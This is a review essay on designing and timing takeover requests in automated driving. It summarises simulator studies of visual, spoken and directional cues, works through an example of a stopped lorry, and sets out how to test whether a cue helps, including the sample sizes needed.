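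Only a tone, speech, a light or vibration can reach someone who is reading. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) showed how often drivers miss a request that appears only on a screen. Twenty-nine people typed city names or searched for shapes on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. Seven seconds before a collision, an icon appeared either straight ahead, as if on the windscreen, or on a second tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. The icon apparently came without a sound. Drivers took over by pressing a button on the wheel.

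Drivers missed 3 of about 116 takeover requests when the icon appeared on the windscreen and 15 of about 116 when it appeared on the side tablet. When they noticed the icon, they responded in an average of 2.59 seconds with the windscreen and 2.78 seconds with the tablet. The difference in response time was significant only when the researchers counted each missed request as a seven-second response. The icon's position therefore mainly affected whether drivers saw it, and a tone might have prevented most of the misses. Drivers also steered closer to the ideal path after a request on the windscreen, which a tone would not necessarily achieve.

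Gomaa and colleagues recommend lower displays for hazards in simple surroundings, but this is hard to reconcile with their results. They classed the slower city roads as simple, yet the windscreen display helped most there, by about 0.75 seconds. On the faster country roads, it made no significant difference.

Using several channels at once makes it more likely that one of them gets through, but it can also annoy the operator. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) cites driving experiments in which people reacted faster to an icon with a tone than to an icon alone. In other experiments it cites, people generally preferred combined signals but were more annoyed by each added channel, especially vibration. *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) notes that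 sounds designed to get attention tend to irritate drivers. In Kim's simulator experiments, announcing the car's manoeuvres with sound increased trust and acceptance, but this was during ordinary automated driving, where a pleasant sound matters more than in an emergency.

### Speech with pictures, and short phrases

Gundappa and colleagues tested speech and pictures together on 400 online participants, who acted as controllers of a simulated drone. They watched the drone fly itself into a hazard, such as strong wind at high altitude. After a beep, they had ten seconds to take in the situation and then up to seven more to choose one of six actions, such as "Go down" or "Land immediately". One group heard only beeps. A second group also saw the icons for the relevant readings light up. A third group saw the icons light up and heard a sentence about the problem.

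Across all 20 scenarios, people chose a correct action 48.7% of the time with beeps alone, 51.3% with icons and 57.3% with icons and speech. The paper's main analysis gives a larger benefit, with 67.6% correct for icons and speech, because it leaves out seven scenarios that the researchers chose after looking at the results. In five of the seven, the drone had a broken propeller or camera and an obstacle in its path, and many people tried to land where landing was impossible.

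The published averages imply that people with icons and speech chose correctly in only about 38% of those seven scenarios, compared with about 49% for people who heard only beeps. (The beeps-only figure is identical to two decimal places in the full and reduced sets, so one may be a mistake.) The message told people what was wrong and they responded sensibly, but nothing drew their attention to the icon showing that they couldn't land. A message that prompts an action should also mention anything that rules that action out. For example, "Left lane blocked" tells a driver who sees a lorry and wants to swerve that they can't go left.

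A fourth group heard fragments instead of sentences. "Strong wind! High altitude!" took 2.1 seconds to say, while "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude." took 3.2. People who heard full sentences chose correctly slightly more often, though not significantly so, and both groups responded equally fast. But everyone had to wait until the ten seconds were over before choosing, so a shorter message did not let them act sooner. A driver at 110 km/h travels 34 metres in the 1.1 seconds that the fragments saved. The result is a reason to use full sentences when there is plenty of time, since they may be easier to understand, but it is weak evidence about what to use in the last eight seconds before a collision.

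The researchers also left about a second and a half of silence between the beep and the voice. A drone controller has time for that pause, but a car would travel 46 metres during it. In a fifth version, each icon lit up only when the voice mentioned it. This did no better than lighting them all at the start, and people tended to respond more slowly. Pictures should probably appear as soon as the system has the information, without waiting for the voice.

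### What drivers tell each other

Another way to choose the words is to listen to what people say when they hand over control to another person. Clark, Stanton and Revell, in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, paired 40 drivers in a simulated car with two steering wheels. Each pair passed control back and forth about once a minute on a motorway. At first they could say whatever they liked, and in 85% of these handovers one driver said only that they were handing over and the other only that they accepted.

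The pairs then tried four set methods. Two used a checklist of hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action. In one, the incoming driver repeated each item, and in the other, they answered questions about it. In the third method, the incoming driver asked whatever they wanted to know. The fourth was a silent 60-second countdown. When the pairs could choose freely again, bare exchanges fell to 30% of handovers, and the drivers mentioned an average of 1.6 kinds of information, up from 0.4.

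Drivers rated both checklists as more work and less usable than open questions or the countdown, and many found it frustrating to repeat information back. But eight people called the countdown unsafe and seven called it stressful, even though it gave them a full minute, which suggests that drivers want some information. When they could ask questions, they asked mostly about immediate threats, speed and what they would have to do next.

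These were calm handovers between people who could both see the road, so the incoming driver had little to catch up on. A driver with eight seconds to take over also has no time for a conversation. Conversation suits a ship's officer or a remote supervisor with several minutes, who could ask the system about one vessel or vehicle instead of listening to a full list. For the driver, the study is more useful as a guide to what the message should include, which is other traffic and the next action but not fuel.

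### Action before explanation

*Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (Chen, Li and Chen, 2026) compared showing all the information at once with showing it in stages. Twenty-one people aged 20 to 30 watched videos from a self-driving car that was seven seconds from a broken-down vehicle or roadworks. The windscreen display had three parts: a request to take over, the reason, and a suggested manoeuvre such as changing lanes to the right. In the staged version, the request appeared immediately, the reason after 1.5 seconds and the manoeuvre after 3 seconds.

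People rated the staged version more usable (78 out of 100, compared with 70). They also looked at the display sooner and about half as often. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the display showed less for the first three seconds, which may partly explain why people looked less often. Nobody had to take over, so a late suggestion had no consequences for them.

In the lorry case, if the car were waiting for the driver to brake, advice that came after three seconds would leave only one second to begin a firm stop. Chen and colleagues' order follows the three levels of situation awareness, but a driver who must act quickly can start braking before understanding why. The action should come first, with the reason straight after it, before the driver has time to try something else.

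Explanations can also delay an operator's first movement. Gundappa and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Walch and colleagues in which drivers took hold of the wheel later when the takeover request included an explanation. Those drivers didn't need to understand the scene to respond correctly, so the explanation could only slow them down.

Chen and colleagues also tested moving graphics, with a pulsing icon, text that changed colour and a line flowing along the suggested path. People looked at these for longer (0.25 seconds per look, compared with 0.22) but no sooner. Staging helped people to find the display quickly and understand it, but only when the graphics were still. This is a reason to use still pictures on the road view, since a driver who has just looked up should be watching the traffic through the windscreen.

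### How early to speak

*Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared an early notice with an explanation. Twenty-three people in their twenties played a number game on a tablet while a simulated car drove through a city towards roadworks, with another vehicle behaving dangerously ahead. A beep 15 seconds before the roadworks signalled them to take over. Each person tried four versions, then ranked them.

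| Version | 30 seconds before | 15 seconds before | Average rank (1 = best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.6 |
| Explanation | Nothing | Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.5 |
| Early notice | Notice | Beep | 1.87 | 2.5 |
| Early notice and explanation | Notice and explanation | Beep | 1.70 | 5.4 |

People clearly preferred the two versions with an early notice to the two without one. Adding the explanation made no significant difference to the rankings, with or without the early notice. People seemed to feel less hurried with the notice alone than with both the notice and the explanation, although Wiehr and colleagues do not report a separate test of that difference. Eight people complained that the combined version took too long or contained too much information.

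One version of the explanation described a red car's lane changes over the previous ten seconds, speculated about its driver and ended with the instruction to take over. Its 35 words take 14 seconds to say at an ordinary pace, so when it came after the beep, it would have lasted almost until the automated car reached the roadworks. One person said they had understood the beep but forgot to take over because the explanation distracted them. A two-second explanation might have done much better, so the experiment is stronger evidence for early notice than against explanations. It also measured only opinions, so it does not show that anyone took over more safely.

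Lu tested an early notice that did affect driving. Forty-one people in a simulator did a task on a tablet while the car approached zebra crossings. In one drive, they got a request to watch the road 12 seconds before reaching each crossing. If pedestrians were crossing, a takeover request followed with five seconds left. In another drive, they got only the takeover request, also with five seconds left.

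The first message is a monitoring request, after which the driver may only need to watch until the car has passed the crossing. In a two-stage warning, by contrast, the driver always has to take over after the first stage. Drivers who got a monitoring request looked at the road, responded faster to the takeover request, kept further from a collision, and reported a lower workload and more trust. The car can issue these requests from a map, so they can come earlier than a warning that depends on its sensors.

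In a third drive, the car issued a request to watch the road but then failed to issue a takeover request when people needed to act. They responded later than when they had received both messages, and some did not respond at all. They were watching the road, but they may have learned to wait for the takeover request. A monitoring request should therefore make clear that the driver may have to act without another warning. Drivers may also start to ignore monitoring requests if most are not followed by a need to act.

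Drivers given more time to take over don't necessarily use it well. In a second experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over before the car stopped driving itself. A countdown showed the time left, and there was no hazard. On average, people took over after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds. They felt more rushed with 4 seconds than with 12, but the time budget made no significant difference to how they drove afterwards or where they looked.

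Gomaa and colleagues suggest giving drivers 12 seconds in complex surroundings, but they did not find that extra time helped more there than in simple ones. Some people waited until the countdown ended, which was reasonable when nothing was in the way. In a hazard, a driver could take a countdown to mean that it is safe to wait when they should already be braking.

### Signals from one side

Like the word "Left", a tone from the left speaker could be a warning or an instruction. It could also announce the car's own manoeuvre, as directional sounds do in Kim's thesis.

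People's instincts don't settle which side an alert should come from. In laboratory tasks, people press a button faster when it is on the same side as the signal, even if the signal's side is irrelevant to the task. This Simon effect could make a hurried driver steer towards the sound, but a driver who takes the sound for a warning would steer away from it.

Petermeijer and colleagues tested in 2017 whether the direction of a takeover request affects which way drivers steer around an obstacle. In a simulator, 24 drivers encountered a stationary vehicle that blocked their lane and could be passed on either side. The takeover request was a sound, a vibration in the seat or both, and came from the left, the right or both sides. Nobody had told the drivers that the side meant anything. Almost all of them passed on the left, as drivers normally do when overtaking, whichever side the signal came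 from. Most had not noticed that some signals had a direction.

Training can teach drivers what the side of a signal means, as it did for the drivers who learned that a vibrating belt marked the side a vehicle was approaching from, but a designer can't assume that someone in a hired car has had this training. It is safer to use a signal's direction to show where to look than where to steer, because steering the wrong way can cause a crash, while looking the wrong way wastes half a second. In the lorry case, the tone and vibration should come from both sides, and only the voice and the road view should indicate "left".

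### Messages written on the spot

Designers can't write a sentence for every possible hazard, so one option is to have software word the message as the situation develops. Wiehr and colleagues propose a system that would plan ahead to predict a handover, use formal logic to work out what makes the situation critical, and turn the result into a spoken explanation. But they prepared the messages that people heard in their experiment. Gundappa and colleagues also prepared theirs in advance, so neither experiment shows how quickly or accurately software could write a message during a real emergency.

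A large language model could describe many more situations than a list of fixed phrases, but the driver in the lorry case has only about two seconds for information. If the model takes one second to write the message, only about one second remains and the car is 31 metres closer. Language models also sometimes add details that are not in the data they were given, as people do. The explanation that Wiehr and colleagues wrote suggested that the other driver "may be ill or drunk", a guess that doesn't change what the listener should do. The researchers worried that people might try to check an explanation instead of preparing to drive.

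In the last few seconds, it is probably safer for the car to play one of a short list of recorded phrases, each tied to a particular sensor reading. "Left lane blocked" would play only if the sensors had detected something in the left lane. A language model might be more useful once the car has stopped, when the driver can ask what happened and a second's delay does no harm. Its answer should still contain only facts from the car's records.

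### The lorry message for 3, 8 and 30 seconds

In the 30-second version, the lorry is still over 900 metres away, too far for the car to detect, so the car relies on a report from another vehicle. Wiehr and colleagues also raise this possibility. The takeover tone is the same in every version so that drivers can learn it.

| Time budget | When | What the driver hears and feels | What appears on the road view | What the car does |
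|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | At once | Soft chime. "Lorry stopped ahead. Get ready to drive." | Nothing | Keeps driving |
| | After 10 seconds | Takeover tone and vibration. "Take over. Lorry in your lane." | Hands-on-wheel symbol; red strip on the left lane whenever it is blocked | Keeps driving |
| | After 20 seconds, if the driver has not responded | "Car braking", then "Left lane blocked" if it is | The same | Brakes firmly |
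| 8 seconds | At once | Takeover tone and vibration. "Car braking. Left lane blocked." | Hands-on-wheel symbol; red strip on the left lane | Brakes firmly |
| 3 seconds | At once | Nothing | "Car braking" | Brakes hard |
| | After stopping | "Stopped for lorry. Check left before moving." | Red strip on the left lane whenever it is blocked | Holds the brakes |

With 30 seconds' warning, the driver gets ten seconds to put the book down and another ten to take over, as the UN rule on automated lane-keeping requires. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts braking about 306 metres from the lorry and stops about 190 metres short of it. The early message leaves out the left lane and the distance because both would soon be out of date. If the report of the lorry might be out of date, the first message should be a monitoring request instead, such as "Lorry reported ahead. Watch the road and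 be ready to brake."

With eight seconds' warning, an early notice is not possible because the car has only just detected the lorry. The voice leaves out the word "lorry", since the driver will see the lorry when they look up. A tone and a symbol replace the spoken words "take over". The symbol stays on until the driver has taken control, in case they forget the tone while listening to the voice. The tone should be short, and the voice should start as soon as it ends.

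Braking at once shortens the time that "Left lane blocked" stays true. The other car draws level after about 2.9 seconds instead of five, only about half a second after the voice finishes. The red strip should stay on after that car has passed, because by then the driver's car will have slowed to about 70 km/h, too slow to pull out safely.

With three seconds left, the car makes no takeover request, because only the car can brake in time. A tone might do harm by making the driver press the brake too gently, which would end the car's own braking. The words "Car braking" appear in case the driver looks up. The spoken message plays once the car has stopped, when the driver again has a decision to make. In a simulator, most drivers whose car had stopped in its lane then pulled out to the left, so the message tells the driver to check that side first.

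### An overloaded version

Each detail in the following message for the eight-second case might seem helpful by itself:

"Attention, please. A white lorry, probably broken down, is 240 metres ahead (80% certain). Your car cannot change lanes. A red car is approaching on the left at 140 kilometres an hour. Brake now, or change lane once it has passed. Please take over."

The message takes almost 20 seconds to say. If the car kept its speed, it would hit the lorry just as the voice began to explain what the car cannot do, about seven seconds before the word "Brake".

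Clark and colleagues judged their spoken handovers by the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules for conversation, all of which the overloaded message breaks. A speaker should say enough but not too much (quantity), say only what they have evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

| Words | Rule broken | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Attention, please" | Quantity | A tone does this in a fraction of a second |
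| "white", "red" | Relation | The colours make no difference to what the driver should do |
| "probably broken down" | Quality | This is a guess |
| "240 metres ahead" | Quality | The lorry is only about 70 metres away when the voice finishes the phrase |
| "80% certain" | Relation | Braking is right either way |
| "Your car cannot change lanes" | Relation | The driver shouldn't change lanes yet either |
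| "at 140 kilometres an hour" | Manner | The driver has to work out whether there is room, when "blocked" would give the answer |
| "Brake now, or change lane once it has passed" | Manner | It offers a choice when there is no time to make one, and the urgent action comes too late |
| "Please take over" | Manner | The request comes last |

Moving the message to the dashboard would not help, because the driver would need around ten seconds to read it at an ordinary speed of about 250 words a minute, with no time left to look at the road.

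## Testing whether a cue helps or only adds load

Nobody has tested the cue "Car braking. Left lane blocked." on drivers. It is based on arithmetic and experiments on other cues, so it could still slow drivers down or make no difference. To find out, a designer first has to decide what to measure. In their review of takeover studies, Liang and colleagues found no agreed standard, and each of the usual measures is incomplete.

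| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | How soon the driver first steers or brakes on purpose | Whether that was the right thing to do |
| Correctness of the decision | How many drivers brake, change lane or wait as the scene requires | How narrowly they avoided a crash |
| Minimum time to collision | The shortest time left before impact at the current speed | Danger from other directions, unless measured separately |
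| Steadiness afterwards | How much steering and speed vary | Whether the driver chose well |
| Gaze | Where the driver looked, and for how long | Whether they understood what they saw |
| Questions while the scene is frozen | What the driver knows at that moment | What they would have done next |
| Questions while the scene is running | What the driver knows, and how fast they can answer | How they would have driven without the question |
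| Self-rated awareness | How well drivers think they understood the scene | Anything they failed to notice |
| NASA Task Load Index | Ratings of mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and own performance | Which part of the task caused the load |

Some researchers combine several measures into one score, and *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) lists three such schemes. A single score makes displays easy to rank, but a faster response can offset a worse decision.

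### When a faster response is not a better one

Takeover time is easy to measure but can be misread. Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022), in *PADA-AD Test*, describe a pilot study in which six people heard an urgent tone in one drive and a soft chime in another. They braked later after the chime but also harder, so their minimum time to collision was about the same. However, the delay led them to steer more sharply and have more trouble keeping their lane.

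A fast response can also be a reflex. Drivers in these tests often braked when nothing in the scene required it, probably because the pedal was the simplest way to switch off the automation. Braking is the right response in the lorry case, so in a test that used only that scene, the reflex would look like a good decision. When Schömig and colleagues cut the time budget from 8 seconds to 5.5, drivers began to respond before they could have taken in the scene, and more of them hit the obstacle.

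A bad cue could have a similar effect. Suppose "Steer left!" gets drivers' hands to the wheel half a second sooner than a tone does, but 10 drivers in 50 pull out in front of the passing car, compared with 2 in 50 after the tone. The cue would look like a success if only takeover time were measured. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) cites experiments by Gold and colleagues in which some interfaces made drivers respond faster but less well.

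*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) suggests why drivers who take over quickly may not drive well afterwards. It analyses 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, apparently the same people whose preferences produced the time-budget rule. Measures of situation awareness helped to predict how soon drivers looked up and pressed the button that gave them control, but added little to predictions of how smoothly they then drove. Spare capacity, which is how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the task, was a better predictor of smoothness. Neither helped to predict minimum time to collision.

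Drivers may also like a cue that doesn't help them. In the same data, the most satisfied drivers tended to be confident, comfortable with risk and quick to finish checking their mirrors. They rated their ability and satisfaction in the same questionnaire, so the two ratings would probably correlate to some extent anyway. Still, a cue could raise satisfaction by making drivers confident enough to skip a check they need.

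### Asking drivers what they know

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 systematic reviews and found the strongest evidence for the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In SAGAT, researchers stop a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hide the displays and ask the operator questions such as "Which lanes are free?" In 85.5% of 152 studies, SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that theory predicted. It did so in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended.

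The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks questions while the task continues and times the answers. It detected the predicted difference in only 64% of studies. In 6 of 15 studies it worsened performance or raised workload, whereas none of 11 studies found either effect with SAGAT.

The comparison appears to come from *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021). Endsley also invented SAGAT, but many different teams ran the studies, which reduces the worry about bias. However, a method gets credit for finding a predicted difference even if the prediction was wrong.

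SAGAT is awkward to use in a takeover. Moens and colleagues recommend waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, leaving three to six minutes between freezes, and asking 10 to 15 questions each time. A takeover lasts only seconds, so it allows only one freeze, and a driver whose screen goes blank two seconds after the request can't show whether they would have braked. Researchers can freeze some takeovers and let the others run to see how drivers respond.

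SPAM suits a takeover even less, because a two-second question would use all the time the driver in the lorry case has for information. It is more reasonable for a ship's officer who has several minutes. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out that stopping to ask questions is a problem on a real road, so SPAM may be the only choice there.

Gaze recordings don't interrupt anyone, but they are hard to interpret. Drivers in the 57-person experiment who spent longer looking in their mirrors also steered and braked more sharply, perhaps because they were struggling. Self-ratings are even easier to collect, but Moens and colleagues conclude that they mostly reflect confidence. People who have just done well also tend to rate their awareness higher.

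Even a cue that raises awareness may not improve driving much. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance, so a designer has to measure both.

### Workload ratings can mislead

In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 drivers took over in a simulator in response to either a pedestrian who stepped into the road or a crashed car. Before the takeover request, they had been doing nothing, having a conversation or doing a memory task. In the pedestrian scenario, they rated mental demand at about 2.7 after the memory task and 3.9 after doing nothing. They also reported less effort and frustration after the memory task.

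Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching the automation with nothing else to do may itself be demanding, or that people neglected the memory task to watch the road. Practice could also explain the result if the drives without a task tended to come first. A lower rating with a new cue would not prove that drivers had more attention left for the road. A better test is whether they still notice things the cue doesn't cover, such as a motorcycle in the other lane.

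The type of hazard affected driving much more than the task did. A takeover, measured from the first control input until the hazard was cleared, lasted about 15 seconds with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds with the crashed car. Part of that difference comes from the scenarios themselves, since a driver can steer round a stationary car but may have to wait for a pedestrian. A designer should therefore test a cue with several hazards and compare versions of it only within the same hazard.

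### How long drivers take to settle

Gruden and colleagues combined two simulator studies with 58 drivers and 704 takeovers on a city route. The car gave five seconds' notice. The researchers divided the time after each takeover into short windows, and treated steering or speed as settled once it no longer differed significantly from later windows. Steering settled about eight seconds after drivers took control, and speed after eight to ten. Heart rate took at least ten seconds, and skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had not settled by the end of the analysis.

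These times may be too short. The last window began 12 seconds after the takeover, so the analysis could not detect slower changes. Gruden and colleagues also cite experiments by Kim and colleagues in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control. This took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments.

If the driver in the lorry case takes control after two seconds, their steering will settle about ten seconds after the request, by which time the car would already have reached the lorry. An experiment that ends once the driver has avoided the lorry would miss much of the recovery. Recording for a further minute would cover most published estimates of recovery time, including the 40 seconds Merat and colleagues found.

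### The PADA-AD test

Schömig and colleagues developed the PADA-AD test (perception, awareness, decision and action in automated driving) for the German car industry's research association, so that laboratories could compare their results. It takes about 15 minutes in a simulator and includes 12 takeovers on a three-lane motorway. Before each takeover, the car drives itself at 100 km/h for about 45 seconds while the driver searches for the largest circle on a low-mounted screen. The takeover request comes eight seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. The obstacle and any traffic behind appear only when the request is given, so drivers can't prepare by glancing up early.

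In eight scenes, the obstacle is in the driver's lane, and the driver has to move one or two lanes to the left or right. In half of these, a faster car is approaching in the lane they need, so they have to brake before moving over. In four other scenes, the driver doesn't need to change lanes. This variety makes it hard to succeed by repeating what worked last time.

To check whether the test could detect the effect of a cue, 20 drivers with an average age of 33 took it twice, once with a yellow light that flashed in the door mirror when a car was approaching in the lane they needed. When a car was approaching, drivers took over faster with the light, but the quality of the manoeuvre and their ratings of the danger did not change. When no car was approaching, they braked unnecessarily slightly less often in the drive with the light, but seemed to take longer to check a mirror. They may have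 learned that no light meant no car, which would be dangerous if a sensor missed one.

In another test with 20 drivers, the time budget was 5.5 seconds. The light no longer made drivers faster, but with it they had fewer collisions with the car behind. Schömig and colleagues settled on eight seconds for the standard test because the shorter budget left drivers too little time to understand the scene. The same light helped in different ways in the two tests, which is a reason to test a cue with more than one time budget.

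The mirror light was never wrong, and drivers practised with it beforehand. In the standard test, practice is optional, and it is discouraged when researchers want to know whether people understand a cue intuitively. The test does not include wrong cues, so a designer has to add them.

### A procedure for the lorry message

The baseline should be a plain takeover request that starts at the same moment as the version with the cue. Otherwise, the test may only show that early notice helps. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that 39 drivers took over better with a monitoring request 30 seconds in advance. The car must also behave identically in every version, because if it braked only when it gave the cue, the test could not separate the effect of the cue from that of the braking.

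In the baseline version of the lorry message, the car brakes and the driver gets the tone, the vibration and the hands-on-wheel symbol. A second version adds the words "Car braking", a third also adds "Left lane blocked", and a fourth also adds the red strip. If drivers do no better with the third version than with the second, the designer can drop "Left lane blocked".

Braking is the obvious response to the lorry scene, and it is correct. The test therefore also needs scenes where braking is wrong and scenes where the message is wrong or incomplete.

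| Scene | Right response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped lorry, car passing on the left | Let the car brake and stay in lane | Whether the message helps in the case it was written for |
| Stopped lorry, left lane free, another lorry close behind | Take over and change lane | Whether drivers brake out of habit |
| Shadow that the car mistakes for a lorry, traffic close behind | Take over and keep up speed | Whether drivers can overrule a false alarm |
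| Stopped lorry, car passing on the left, no mention of the left lane | Let the car brake and stay in lane | Whether drivers take silence to mean that the lane is clear |
| Stopped lorry, left lane free but "blocked", another lorry close behind | Check, then change lane | Whether drivers check the message |

People should do their first takeover without practice, half with the baseline and half with the full message. After that, everyone can try every version, in varying orders. Scenes with wrong or missing advice should come near the end, once people have had time to trust the message, because these scenes will probably make people more careful afterwards.

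The results should list the slowest tenth of drivers separately, along with anyone who never responded. Researchers often leave these drivers out. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 takeovers in which drivers took control too early or forgot to press the button, and Azimi and colleagues excluded trials with no identifiable control input. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of how people steer and brake, but in a test of whether a cue works, a driver who never takes over is the most important result.

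### How many people a test needs

An experiment with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. When the same people try both versions, the number needed is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, 0.84 to 80% power, and *d* is the average difference between the versions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. If a cue saves drivers 0.30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.53 seconds, *d* is 0.57 and the test needs about 25 people. An exact calculation adds one or two.

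Studying the first takeover requires more participants than having each person try both versions, because each person has only one first takeover. With separate groups, detecting an effect of 0.57 standard deviations requires about 50 people in each group.

Collisions need far more. If *p* is the collision rate without the cue and *q* the rate with it, the number in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

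For a fall from 10% to 5%, this gives 431 people per group. A more exact method gives about 435 per group, or 870 in total. None of the takeover experiments described here that used a simulator or a real car had as many as 100 people.

Schömig and colleagues suggest ten people per condition as a practical minimum. But an experiment with two separate groups of ten can reliably detect only very large effects, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. They had this problem when they tested two ways of keeping Level 2 drivers attentive, with ten drivers in each group. Drivers given either aid tended to respond sooner than those given none, but individuals varied so much that no difference was significant.

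A 25-person test can therefore support a claim such as "drivers braked 0.3 seconds sooner", but not "the cue halves collisions". It also can't show that a cue is safe. If none of the 25 drivers crashes, the true collision rate could still be as high as 11%. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, about 300 drivers would have to complete the test without a crash, and the result would apply only to the scenes they drove.

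### Simulators, young drivers and repeated takeovers

Simulators let researchers stage collisions safely and repeat them exactly, but drivers know they can't be hurt. One review covered by Moens and colleagues found that people reacted faster in real driving than in simulators. Schömig and colleagues recommend a simulator that moves, because feeling the car brake affects both how drivers respond and how dangerous the situation seems. Simulator results are probably more reliable for ranking two cues than for predicting how many seconds a driver will need on the road. A sensible compromise is to compare cues in a simulator and then test the best one on a track with a soft obstacle.

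The people in these experiments are also unusually young. Azimi and colleagues' drivers had an average age of 28 and were mostly recruited through a university. Liang and colleagues accepted only people who could drive without glasses, which excludes many older drivers. Schömig and colleagues recommend equal numbers from four age groups, the oldest over 55, but the drivers in their mirror-light tests had average ages of 33 to 35. Age matters for a spoken message because older drivers are more likely to have trouble hearing it.

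Repeated takeovers give more data from each person, but people learn from them. In the first PADA-AD pilot, drivers began to anticipate events, so the researchers used fewer scenes and included more in which no lane change was needed. Someone who has taken over 11 times in 15 minutes is also very different from a driver who has not had to take over in months.

Takeovers by the same person are also not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.3, eight takeovers by one person provide only about as much information as 2.6 takeovers by different people. With eight takeovers per person, the collision test would need about 170 people in each group instead of 435, but most of its data would come from drivers who had already practised.

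### A pass or fail checklist

The designer should decide before the test how large a loss would count as "worse". The cue fails if the result is too uncertain to rule out a loss that large. The limits below are suggestions, since no standard sets them.

| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the comparison fair? | Same alarm onset and same behaviour by the car | The cue comes with earlier notice or extra braking |
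| Does it work the first time? | Without practice, drivers choose at least as well as with a plain request | Drivers need an explanation first |
| Does it improve the response? | More correct decisions, or equally good ones made sooner | Only the hands reach the wheel sooner |
| Does it work when the obvious response is wrong? | Drivers do no worse than with a plain request | More drivers brake or swerve out of habit |
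| Does it leave enough safety margin? | Time to collision is no shorter, ahead or behind | Drivers avoid the hazard but endanger other traffic |
| Does it leave attention for the road? | Drivers still notice hazards that the cue omits | They look at the display and miss them |
| Can drivers cope when it is wrong or missing? | It is right often enough to outweigh the harm measured in those trials | Its mistakes cost more than it gains, or nobody tested them |
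| Does it help slow drivers? | The slowest tenth do no worse, and no more people fail to respond | The average improves but the slowest get worse |
| Do drivers recover? | Steering and speed settle as soon as with a plain request | Driving stays unsteady for longer, or recording stopped too early |
| Does it work for the people who will use it? | The results hold for older drivers too | All the drivers were students |
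| Does the evidence match the claim? | Any claim about collisions rests on enough people to detect the difference | A claim about safety rests on takeover times or opinions |
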